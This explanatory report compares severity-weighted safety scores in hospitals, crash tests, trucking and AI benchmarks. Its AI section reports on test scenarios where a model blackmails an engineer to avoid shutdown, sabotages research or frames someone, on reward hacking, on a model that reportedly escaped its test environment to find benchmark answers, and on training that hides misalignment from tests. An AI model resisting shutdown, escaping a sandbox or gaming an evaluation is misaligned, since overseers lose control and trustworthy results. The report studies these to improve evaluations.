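A bank's 99.9% value at risk is its once-in-a-thousand-years loss, a cut-off that doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it could be. Suppose a bank has a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of losing $10 billion and otherwise loses $10 million. Its 99.9% value at risk is $10 million, and would still be $10 million if the rare loss were $100 billion.

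Expected shortfall is the average outcome in the worst part of the distribution. For this bank, half of the worst 0.1% of years bring the $10 billion loss, so the expected shortfall is about $5 billion. Among AI benchmarks, SHARP's average over the worst 5% of prompts is also an expected shortfall, and HealthBench's worst-at-k applies a similar idea within each conversation.

Expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the cut-off, is even more sensitive to large losses than value at risk, which is the cut-off itself. In the earlier example with 100 losses, expected shortfall is five times the cut-off, or about $7.9 billion. Adding the $300 million loss raises it to 6.6 times a higher cut-off, or about $16.5 billion. That one loss more than doubles expected shortfall, while value at risk rises by 58%. If the multiplier reached 10, expected shortfall would be infinite.

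Expected shortfall is also hard to check. Brehmer and Strokorb cite a proof that no scoring function for expected shortfall alone gives the true value the best average score. A scoring function can do this if forecasters also report value at risk, so an evaluator comparing estimates of expected shortfall should ask for both numbers.

On a benchmark, the measure uses only a small part of the data. The worst 5% of SHARP's 901 prompts is about 45 prompts, and the worst 1% would be nine. The average may depend on even fewer if harm varies widely. Suppose the weights in the 1,000-item example are units of harm, and a model fails one heavy item and 50 routine ones.

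| Heavy items failed | Average harm, all 1,000 items | Average harm, worst 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 2.98 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4.96 |

One more heavy failure raises both expected shortfall and the ordinary average by about two thirds, and patching the failed item lowers both by about two thirds. In this case, expected shortfall is no less noisy than the average and no harder to game. It is more useful when a model gives many moderately bad responses that a large number of good ones would hide in the average.

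## Public safety ratings: hospitals, crash tests and trucking companies

Regulators and insurers have scored hospitals, cars and trucking companies for safety for many years. The scores affect sales, reputations and inspections, so the organisations have good reason to care which results count most. These systems show how real organisations fare under weighted scores, although nobody set them up as experiments and several things usually changed at once. Some of the changes were still abrupt enough to reveal the effects of the weights.

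### How a formula set the weights for American hospitals

Since July 2016, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, has given most American hospitals between one and five stars. In December 2017, the rating combined 57 measures in seven groups. CMS set the group weights at 22% each for mortality, safety of care, readmission and patient experience, and 4% each for effectiveness, timeliness and medical imaging. It used a statistical model to set the weights within each group.

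Adelman (2020), in *An Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance*, explains how this latent variable model worked. It assumed that each hospital has a single hidden level of quality in each group, which affects all of the group's measures:

result on a measure = average result + loading × hidden quality + random error

If all the results are on a common scale, a measure's loading is its correlation with the hidden quality. The hospital's score for the group is the model's best estimate of that quality. For a hospital that reports every measure and has average patient numbers, each measure's weight in the estimate is proportional to

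loading ÷ (1 − loading²)

This gives 0.67 for a loading of 0.5, 4.7 for a loading of 0.9, and about 50 for a loading of 0.99. A measure with a loading of 0.99, which tracks the hidden quality almost perfectly, gets about 75 times the weight of one with a loading of 0.5.

The formula does not include severity, so a deadly infection gets a large weight only if hospitals that do badly on it also tend to do badly on the group's other measures. CMS wanted a method that would adjust the weights as measures were added or removed, without officials having to choose each one by hand.

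The model works well if a group has one underlying quality. Analysts usually want a single factor to explain at least 70% of the variation between hospitals before they rely on it. Adelman notes that the leading factor explained only 20% to 40% in most of the CMS groups. Patient experience was the one exception.

### Rush University Medical Center's missing stars

In May 2018, CMS sent Rush University Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Chicago, a preview of its July rating. Rush had dropped from five stars to three, although it had improved on many measures. Its staff rebuilt the CMS model to find out why.

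They found that one measure had dominated the safety group in earlier ratings. PSI-90 is a composite of ten complications, such as pressure sores and infections after surgery. Butler, in *Chicago Hospital Finds Glitch in Medicare’s Hospital Compare Statistical Calculations*, reports Rush's estimate that PSI-90 accounted for about 98% of a hospital's safety performance. Adelman gets an even higher figure from the December 2017 data, with a weight of 23.13 points for PSI-90 and 0.09 for the other seven safety measures combined. (The points are an approximation, so they don't add up to exactly 22.)

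In the July 2018 data, nearly all of this weight moved to complications after hip and knee replacements, which affect far fewer patients, so about a fifth of a hospital's total score depended on these two kinds of operation. Hospital Peer Review's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated* (2018) dates the move to the December 2017 release, but Adelman's figures for that release rule this out.

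A CMS spokesperson told Hospital Peer Review that Rush's analysis was "inaccurate" and that nobody had demonstrated a miscalculation. Another official said the change in ratings was no surprise because CMS had updated the PSI-90 measure. CMS had a point, since the model had apparently worked as designed. But the model had produced weights that no expert would have chosen, and CMS did not defend them in its reply.

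CMS postponed the July release. When it published new ratings on 28 February 2019, PSI-90 was dominant again and Rush had four stars, according to Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings*. Rush had gone from five stars to three to four in little more than a year. Rush said that changes in measurement explained such moves better than changes in care did. It had an interest in saying so because it had lost a star, but the shift in the weights supports its claim.

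### The knife edge

Adelman calls this behaviour "knife-edge" instability and reproduces it with four imaginary measures. A is correlated with B, and C with D, but the two pairs are unrelated. Because the model allows only one hidden quality, it gives all the weight to the pair with the stronger correlation. If the correlation is 0.499 for A and B and 0.501 for C and D, then C and D get all the weight, and a tiny change in the national data reverses the result.

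Suppose a hospital scores 1.0 on measures A and B and 0 on measures C and D, in units where 0 is the national average. The next year it improves to 1.2 on A and B and 0.4 on C and D. If the weight moves from A and B to C and D between the two years, its score, the average of the measures that carry weight, falls from 1.0 to 0.4 even though the hospital improved on all four measures.

The model can also give no weight to measures that are clearly related to the others. In another of Adelman's examples, A has a correlation of 0.5 with both B and C. If A measured the underlying quality perfectly, and B and C were related only through that quality, the correlation between B and C would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Whenever their actual correlation is 0.25 or less, the model puts all the weight on A.

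CMS considered splitting PSI-90 into its ten components, which might have stopped it from dominating but would probably have made the instability worse. *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), a letter to CMS from AAMC, the association of American medical schools and teaching hospitals, cites CMS's own trial figures. With PSI-90 split up, the loading of the hip and knee measure moved by more than 0.50 between periods, even though that measure had not changed.

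Economists have proposed random weights as a defence against gaming because, in theory, cautious organisations that can't predict the weights will spread their effort. The hospital ratings had unpredictable weights by accident, and managers complained that they couldn't tell where to focus. The AAMC's chief healthcare officer warned that ratings which ignored real improvement would discourage staff. These complaints came from the people being rated, and neither Rush nor Adelman measured what hospitals did. CMS published its code and data, so a hospital could have discovered before 2018 that PSI-90 was almost the only safety measure that mattered. The episode is strong evidence that badly chosen weights make scores unstable, but it doesn't show whether hospitals targeted the heavily weighted measure.

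### PSI-90's own weights

PSI-90 weights its ten complications by severity, which makes the episode stranger. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the federal agency that designed PSI-90, revised it around 2016 so that each complication's weight reflects both how common it is and how much harm it does:

weight ∝ number of cases × Σ (extra probability of an outcome × badness of that outcome)

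The sum covers the bad outcomes that can follow a complication, including death. The agency estimated the extra probabilities from patient records, and the badness of each outcome is a value judgment.

In an invented example, 2,000 patients a year get sepsis after surgery. Sepsis raises their risk of death, which has a badness of 1, by 20 percentage points, and their risk of lasting kidney damage, which has a badness of 0.3, by 10 points. The harm per case is 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23, so the total harm is 2,000 × 0.23 = 460. Another 5,000 patients get pressure sores, with a harm per case of 0.06 and a total harm of 300. Weights are proportional to total harm, so sepsis weighs about 1.5 times as much as pressure sores, although it is less than half as common.

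PSI-90's weights multiply exposure by severity, as an estimate of expected harm requires, and NOHARM cites it as a model for its own score. But the star ratings put PSI-90 in a group of measures whose weights were not based on harm. PSI-90's share of the safety score was close to 100% in one set of data and much smaller in the next.

The AAMC wanted CMS to drop PSI-90. Eight of its ten components concern surgery, which teaching hospitals do more of, and the billing records it uses leave out much of what makes some patients riskier than others. The most serious objection is surveillance bias, in which hospitals that look harder for complications find more of them. Suppose two hospitals each have 20 blood clots per 1,000 operations, but one finds 18 and the other finds 8. The more careful hospital looks more than twice as dangerous. The AAMC represents the hospitals that would gain from dropping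 the measure, but the problem is real, and weighting the measure heavily makes it worse by rewarding hospitals for looking less.

### Adelman's alternative

Adelman's method gives each hospital its own weights. It is based on the principles that hospitals should be compared with the best performers and that measures affecting more patients should usually count for more.

To score a hospital, the method first defines an ideal hospital with the country's best result on every measure. It then moves from the real hospital's results towards the ideal until it reaches the limit of what mixtures of the best real hospitals achieve. That point is a "virtual hospital". The method picks the weights that bring the real hospital's score as close as possible to the virtual one's, and breaks ties by using the weights most favourable to the real hospital. The weights are constrained by the fixed group shares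 and the number of patients behind each measure, so a hospital's best result can't get all the weight.

Adelman proves that a hospital's score cannot fall if the hospital gets no worse on any measure and the best results and patient numbers stay the same. The CMS model did not guarantee this.

The table compares the weights of the safety measures in the December 2017 data. Adelman's weights are averages over hospitals, so they do not add up to exactly 22 either.

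| Safety measure | CMS model | Adelman's method |
|---|---|---|
| PSI-90 | 23.13 | 17.13 |
| Hip and knee complications | 0.03 | 6.60 |
| *C. difficile* infection | 0.01 | 1.14 |
| Urinary infection from a catheter | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Bloodstream infection from a central line | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| MRSA bloodstream infection | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Infection after colon surgery | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Infection after hysterectomy | 0.01 | 0.01 |

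Adelman's weights are much more stable, but they depend mostly on how many patients are at risk rather than on how the measures correlate. Bloodstream infections, which kill many of the patients who get them, still receive almost no weight because few patients are at risk. In the effectiveness group, 3.7 of the 4 points go to the share of patients who leave the emergency department without being seen. Adelman acknowledges that the method treats measures within a group as equally important to a patient. He suggests multiplying the patient numbers by an adjustment factor, which would be a severity weight that someone would have to choose.

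When Adelman divided 3,692 hospitals into fifths by score, 71% were in the same fifth under both methods and only 66 moved by two or more. The methods disagreed most on critical access hospitals, which are small and rural, and nearly half of these changed fifths. None of them reported PSI-90, so the CMS model gave them all a safety score close to the average, whatever their infection rates. An AI developer could benefit in the same way by skipping the most heavily weighted part of a benchmark, if the evaluator fills the gap with an average.

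### Simple averages and a limit on stars

In 2021, CMS replaced the latent variable model with a simple average of the measures in each group. It also merged the three smallest groups into one with a weight of 12% and began comparing hospitals only with others that report the same number of groups, according to AAMC's *Digging deeper into your Overall Hospital Star Rating* (2021).

When a hospital reports eight safety measures, each now counts for 2.75% of the total score, so none can move the hospital by two stars on its own. If a hospital reports only three, each counts for 7.3%. The new weights are predictable and easy to explain, but they still ignore severity. PSI-90, which covers ten complications, gets the same weight as infections after one type of surgery.

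The average also lets good results elsewhere make up for poor safety. In November 2025, CMS announced a rule that limits this for hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety of care (CMS, 2025). These hospitals can receive at most four stars in 2026, and from 2027 they will instead automatically lose one star if they have at least three safety measures (Mondaq, *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*).

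CMS tried both steps on 2024 data for 2,847 hospitals. The cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 hospitals (0.5%), so it was rare for a hospital with poor safety results to earn five stars. The one-star reduction would have lowered the ratings of 459 (16%). It also brings some noise back into the ratings, because hospitals just above and just below the cut-off may be equally safe, and which of them loses a star can depend on as few as three measures. A quarter of hospitals will always be in the lowest quarter, even if all of them become safer.

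### Crash tests on one side of the car

Crash tests provide much better evidence of targeting. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012, it introduced the small overlap test, in which a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front, much as it would when clipping a tree or a pole. The impact misses the main beams that absorb energy in other frontal crashes, and only 3 of the first 11 models tested rated good or acceptable.

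Carmakers responded quickly by strengthening their cars' structures. But IIHS had tested only the driver's side, and in 2016 it checked whether the passenger's side had improved as well. It crashed seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings on the passenger's side.

| Result on the passenger's side | Number of SUVs |
|---|---|
| Good | 1 |
| Acceptable | 3 |
| Marginal | 2 |
| Poor | 1 |

In the worst case, the Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed about 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's.

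This comparison is unusually good evidence of cause because the two sides of a car have the same manufacturer, model year and budget, and differ here mainly in that only one counted towards the rating. Two other things could contribute to the difference, but neither comes close to explaining 13 inches. Choosing cars for their good driver's-side results would make the other side look slightly worse by chance, since some of those results were probably lucky, and engine bays aren't perfectly symmetrical. The sample was small and covered only one type of vehicle, so it can't show how common the practice was across the industry.

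Concentrating on the driver's side was partly justified. Every car on the road has a driver, and many have no front passenger, so strengthening the driver's side first protects more people for the same money. IIHS said it had encouraged carmakers to begin there if that let them improve more models sooner. The problem was that some carmakers did not go on to strengthen the passenger side.

IIHS introduced a passenger-side rating in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it tested were rated good. From 2018, a car needed at least an acceptable passenger-side rating to win the institute's top award. The 13 cars can't be compared cleanly with the 2016 SUVs because they were a different class of vehicle. Carmakers also knew by then that the test was coming.

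Cars with good ratings also have fewer driver deaths. IIHS found that drivers of cars rated good in its older moderate overlap test, in which 40% of the car's front hits a barrier, were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Drivers of cars rated good in its side-impact test were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Careful drivers may choose highly rated cars, which would exaggerate the benefit, but this is unlikely to explain most of a 70% difference.

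Carmakers therefore designed for a few published tests and made cars safer in thousands of crashes that nobody had tested, partly because a stronger frame protects people when a car hits a tree as well as a test barrier. Narrow patching is probably easier for AI developers, since a model can learn to refuse ten particular prompts and still answer the eleventh. Evaluators can still easily copy the 2016 experiment by writing severe items in matched pairs, publishing one of each pair and keeping the other secret. If models improve only on the published items, developers have fixed only what was tested, like carmakers who strengthened only the tested side of the car.

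### Trucking violations

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) scores American trucking and bus companies to decide which ones to warn or investigate. Its Safety Measurement System, which dates from 2010, uses crash reports and about 3.5 million roadside inspections a year. Each violation has a severity weight from 1 to 10 within its category, such as unsafe driving or vehicle maintenance. For unsafe driving, the calculation is

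score = Σ (severity weight × time weight) ÷ (number of vehicles × adjustment for mileage)

Recent violations have higher time weights, and no inspection can add more than 30 severity points to a category. FMCSA then ranks each company against others with similar numbers of inspections or violations. Most companies in the worst 35% for unsafe driving become candidates for intervention. A 2015 law hid freight companies' rankings from the public, so these companies face more pressure from regulators than from customers.

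When FMCSA introduced the weights, it argued that ten levels would separate violations well enough without implying more precision than the analysis supported. Critics, including the National Academy of Sciences, later objected that the weights depended too much on expert opinion.

FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) announced a much simpler scale. A violation will have a weight of 2 if it is serious enough for an inspector to order the driver or vehicle off the road, or, in the unsafe driving category, to disqualify the driver. All others will have a weight of 1.

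Suppose one company has a single violation weighted 10 and another has four violations weighted 2 each. The first company looks worse on the old scale, by 10 points to 8. On the new scale, if only the first company's violation gets the higher weight, the second company looks worse, by 4 points to 2. The new scale is also less sensitive to single events. If a company has nine minor violations and one major one, the major one makes up 53% of the total on the old scale and 18% on the new one.

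FMCSA will also combine more than 2,000 violation codes into about 100 groups and count each group only once per inspection. Without this grouping, a company can get a worse score for the same faulty brake if the inspector lists each defective part instead of recording a single violation. Similarly, a benchmark with ten rewordings of one request counts the same weakness ten times.

Several industry groups accepted that ten levels were too many but thought two were too few to separate minor violations from dangerous ones. The American Bus Association warned that the change could hide how strongly particular violations are linked to crashes. FedEx welcomed it because outlying violations would have less effect. FMCSA replied that recording whether a violation had occurred mattered more than giving it its own weight, because badly run companies tend to have many kinds of violations.

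### How FMCSA tested the new weights

FMCSA's *New Prioritization Methodology* (2022) describes the tests behind the proposal. FMCSA applied each version of the method to data from September 2016 to September 2018, then counted the flagged companies' crashes over the next two years. A better method flags companies that go on to have more crashes.

| Version | Later crashes per 100 vehicles, flagged companies |
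|---|---|
| Every violation has a weight of 1 | 6.71 |
| Every violation group has a weight of 1 | 6.74 |
| Every violation group has a weight of 1 or 2 | 6.95 |

The national rate was 5.00. Adding the second level improved the result by about 3%, while grouping the violations made almost no difference. FMCSA gives no margins of error, but a later version of the test included about 87,000 crashes. If crashes were independent, a rate based on that many would typically vary by about 0.3% by chance. Crashes at the same company aren't independent, so the real margin is wider, but the gain from the second level is probably not due to chance.

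This comparison leaves out the old scale of 1 to 10, so it cannot show that two levels work as well as ten. FMCSA did compare the existing system with its whole package of changes. The companies flagged under the package had a crash rate of 7.77, compared with 7.08 under the existing system, and the package flagged 3% more companies. But the package also changed the categories, the rankings and the cut-offs for intervention. The simpler weights may have contributed to the improvement, or the other changes may have made up for a small loss.

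The test was also biased in favour of the new method. FMCSA used the old system throughout the test, sending warnings and investigators to the companies it flagged. If these interventions prevented crashes, they lowered those companies' later crash rate. Companies that only the new method would have flagged were less likely to get this attention. Some of the 10% improvement could therefore be due to the old system preventing crashes.

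Another change addresses a fault similar to the hospitals' knife edge. Under the existing system, a company can improve its score and still fall in the ranking because one extra inspection moves it into a different comparison group. FMCSA counted 261 cases between December 2020 and January 2021 in which a company's score improved but its ranking worsened by more than 10 percentiles. The largest jump was 35.9 percentiles. A new formula that blends neighbouring comparison groups eliminated every jump above 10 percentiles. FMCSA could have fixed this without changing the severity weights.

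The new scale is not yet in use. The 2024 notice left the launch date to a later announcement, and FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), revised in June 2026, still uses weights from 1 to 10.

### Predicting crashes and preventing them

FMCSA's tests measure how well violations predict crashes, which is different from how much harm the violations cause. The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) makes this distinction. A company that neglects minor maintenance may have more crashes because it neglects maintenance in general, so a broken licence plate lamp can help identify a dangerous company without causing a crash.

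Simple weights can work well in trucking if most violations are symptoms of the same bad management, because counting violations is then nearly as informative as weighting them. The same approach would be risky for an AI benchmark unless routine failures also predicted severe ones, which they did only roughly in Wang's study of factual errors. FMCSA could check its simple weights against crash records, but AI evaluators seldom have a comparable record of harm.

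Even in trucking, the prediction may weaken once companies respond to the new weights. On the old scale, removing a violation with a weight of 1 was worth a tenth as much as removing one with a weight of 10. On the new scale, it will be worth at least half as much as removing any other. A company could reasonably replace its lamps first, which would improve its score but prevent very few crashes. FMCSA's tests can't detect this, because the companies in them were responding to the old weights.

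If every company switches to the new weights on the same day, a before-and-after comparison won't isolate their effect on crashes either, because traffic, inspection practices and the economy will also change. FMCSA could learn much more by first applying the new weights to a random selection of companies and comparing their crashes with everyone else's.

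## Gaming and fragile results on AI leaderboards and safety tests

There appears to be no documented case of a developer targeting the heavily weighted items in a severity-weighted safety benchmark. This is only weak evidence that developers wouldn't do this, because few safety benchmarks weight by severity, so developers have had few chances. The closest evidence comes from other AI tests. On one, a handful of tasks decides the result although nobody gave them heavy weights. On others, developers have tried many versions of a model before publishing a score, or trained a model on cases like those in the test.

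### A few long tasks and one curve

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks AI progress using a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The measure concerns capability rather than safety, but it shows how a few items can dominate a result even when they are not heavily weighted.

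The current test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the calculation. METR runs the model several times on every task and fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, METR's results imply an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The curve predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks.

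METR weights tasks only to stop groups of similar ones from dominating. A task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task on its own, and dropping these weights changes the results by less than 10%. Long tasks get their influence from the way the curve is fitted. The best-fitting curve predicts the same weighted number of successes as the model achieved, so when a model solves one more long task, the curve has to shift until its predicted total matches. Predictions for easy tasks are already near 100%, so the increase has to come from tasks near or above the horizon. If there are few of those, the horizon has to move a long way.

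When METR replaced Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had made the fitted curve of success rate against task length shallower. Without them, a steeper curve fitted better and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A model can therefore improve on some tasks, get no worse on any other, and still receive a lower result. Adelman's method for scoring hospitals was designed to prevent this.

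### The argument over 14 tasks

In December 2025, a critic of METR's time horizon measure pointed out that the leading models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. Suppose those tasks are evenly spread across the range on a logarithmic scale, and a model solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. Each further task solved then raises the horizon by about 10%, and seven double it. Seven tasks were about 4% of the 170 in the test at the time, and the best models had been taking about seven months to double their horizon.

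The topics of these tasks were also public. Many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. Many of the others involved machine-learning engineering. The critic argued that a developer could raise its model's horizon by buying or generating training material on those topics.

The same contests may have lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result. The model completed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the six or so two-to-four-hour tasks, most of which were cybersecurity contests. These failures lowered its estimated horizon to just under one hour. The critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cyberattacks for safety reasons, which would mean that this precaution lowered the estimate of its general ability.

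The critique showed that the result was sensitive and that developers had enough information to exploit it. It didn't show how much training on such contests would raise a horizon, or that any developer had trained on them to improve its result. Developers have commercial reasons to train models on programming and security anyway. A model trained on many contests would gain a real skill, so part of the increase in its horizon would be deserved, but the result would still overstate its ability at other work of the same length.

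METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026 it published a researcher's response to criticisms of the measure. The researcher, who had worked on the original paper, had no idea whether the true value was nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and agreed that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. But the paper's main result was the trend over several years. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so a twofold error in one model's horizon barely changes the slope of that trend.

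This is a good defence of the long-run trend, but it doesn't help anyone compare two current models, which is the usual purpose of a safety benchmark.

Later that month, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced a larger test, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 tasks taking eight hours or more instead of 14. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from about 11 times the lower end to about 4 times. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

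The new tasks made the estimates more precise, but they also changed the results. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which would slightly change what the estimates measure.

### Public tasks and private tasks

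METR keeps most of its tasks private, but 34 of the 228 are public. To see whether the public tasks affected the results, it recalculated every model's horizon without them. Most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this fall came from RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5's success rates were between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6's were between 86% and 100%.

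Training on the public tasks would produce this pattern, so METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of them. METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop is mostly noise, because the result depends on a few tasks.

The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because all five RE-Bench tasks are public. Removing the public tasks also removes a whole type of task that this model happens to be good at. Matched pairs of tasks, with one of each pair kept secret, would have distinguished between the two explanations. The five RE-Bench tasks, about 2% of the test, accounted for nearly all of a 40% change.

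Newer models have since become too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls it "nearly saturated", and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR also searches each model's runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. A model can do this without its developer deciding to game the test. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an August 2026 case in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, escaped its test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

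METR's reasons for not reporting a 99% time horizon also apply to safety benchmarks. METR estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 in only about 5% of tests, so a perfect score would be good evidence of a lower failure rate. The share of broken tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because no model could demonstrate 99% reliability if 2% of the tasks were broken. The acceptable failure rate for severe hazards is usually well below 1%, so a benchmark for them would need even more tasks and an even smaller share of broken ones.

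### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million head-to-head comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons in early 2025 to find models that developers were testing privately.

The sample included 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories. The site let developers withhold the scores of private versions, which made selective submission possible.

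This is solid evidence that developers tested many versions, but it doesn't show how much they gained, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores. They estimated the gain by simulation, and the paper gives two different figures: about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary, and about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. The gain can be smaller with more versions only if the versions' scores differ less. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 50 about 57%.

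In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, objects that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in.

LMArena's figure is about what luck alone would produce. A score based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. The figure seems to leave out real differences between versions. LMArena considers those legitimate because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable, but a version can be better at pleasing the site's voters without being better at anything else.

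Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. The difference was consistent with noise, but a developer that publishes only the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

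Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the site, and LMArena was defending its product. They still disagree about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues believe only some developers knew they could test many versions, while LMArena cites a policy published in March 2024 and says the option was open to everyone.

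LMArena had been counting votes from the start of private testing, so a model's first public score could include the lucky votes that got it chosen. If a developer tests more than ten versions at once, LMArena has agreed to label the chosen version's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 votes from after its release.

New votes dilute the effect of luck in earlier ones. A lucky gain of 14 points from 3,000 votes falls to 7 points when the total reaches 6,000 votes, and to about 1.4 points at 30,000. A safety benchmark with fixed items gets no new data, so a lucky version keeps its advantage. Heavy weights make that advantage larger.

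The dispute also covered training on data from the site. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of this data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 fixed prompts. Raising the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a language-model judge and is not the real leaderboard, which is a fair objection to any claim about Arena scores. The experiment is still good evidence that training on material similar to a test can improve the test result much more than it improves the model.

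### Training against a test of severe misbehaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a similar experiment on a safety test, in this case attempts to fix agentic misalignment. In the test, a model works on its own in a fictional company and can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. In other scenarios, it has a reason to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

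The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept the responses in which the model resisted the temptation. They then improved the responses by including more of the model's ethical reasoning. The other approach replaced these scenarios with "difficult advice" data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

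| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows have almost the same test result, so the test alone can't distinguish between them. Anthropic also ran automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Training on scenarios similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits, but the model trained on difficult advice did better on them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on similar scenarios is risky because it weakens the test's ability to detect misalignment without making the model much better behaved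 in general.

This is the documented case closest to narrow patching of severe items. The commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had some training on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence of cause.

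This case differs from gaming because Anthropic was trying to fix a fault that its own tests had found, and it published the method's failure. The test also reports a plain rate of misbehaviour, with no severity weights. But a developer can produce a narrow patch even when it is honestly trying to make a model safer, and weighting the tested scenarios heavily would make that method more tempting.

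The result also shows that hidden items can miss a narrow patch. The model had trained on scenarios similar to those in the test, and it did well on test scenarios it had not seen. In NOHARM's experiment, secret cases did expose a model that had trained on the public ones, because that model had mostly memorised answers. The patch in this result was broader than memorisation, and detecting it took different kinds of audits from the test. An evaluator who wants to know whether a hazard has really fallen should test it in settings that look nothing like the benchmark's items.

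Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on the test's cases to fix a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak, where the tested behaviour is the whole problem.

### Removing a dangerous skill

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, less capable of cyberattacks. It planned to let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Training a model to refuse offers limited protection once its weights are public, because users can remove the refusals with further training. Moonshot instead removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) connects the decision to concern that increasingly autonomous AI could accelerate hacking.

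Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, so their effect is easy to measure. Constantin reports these scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

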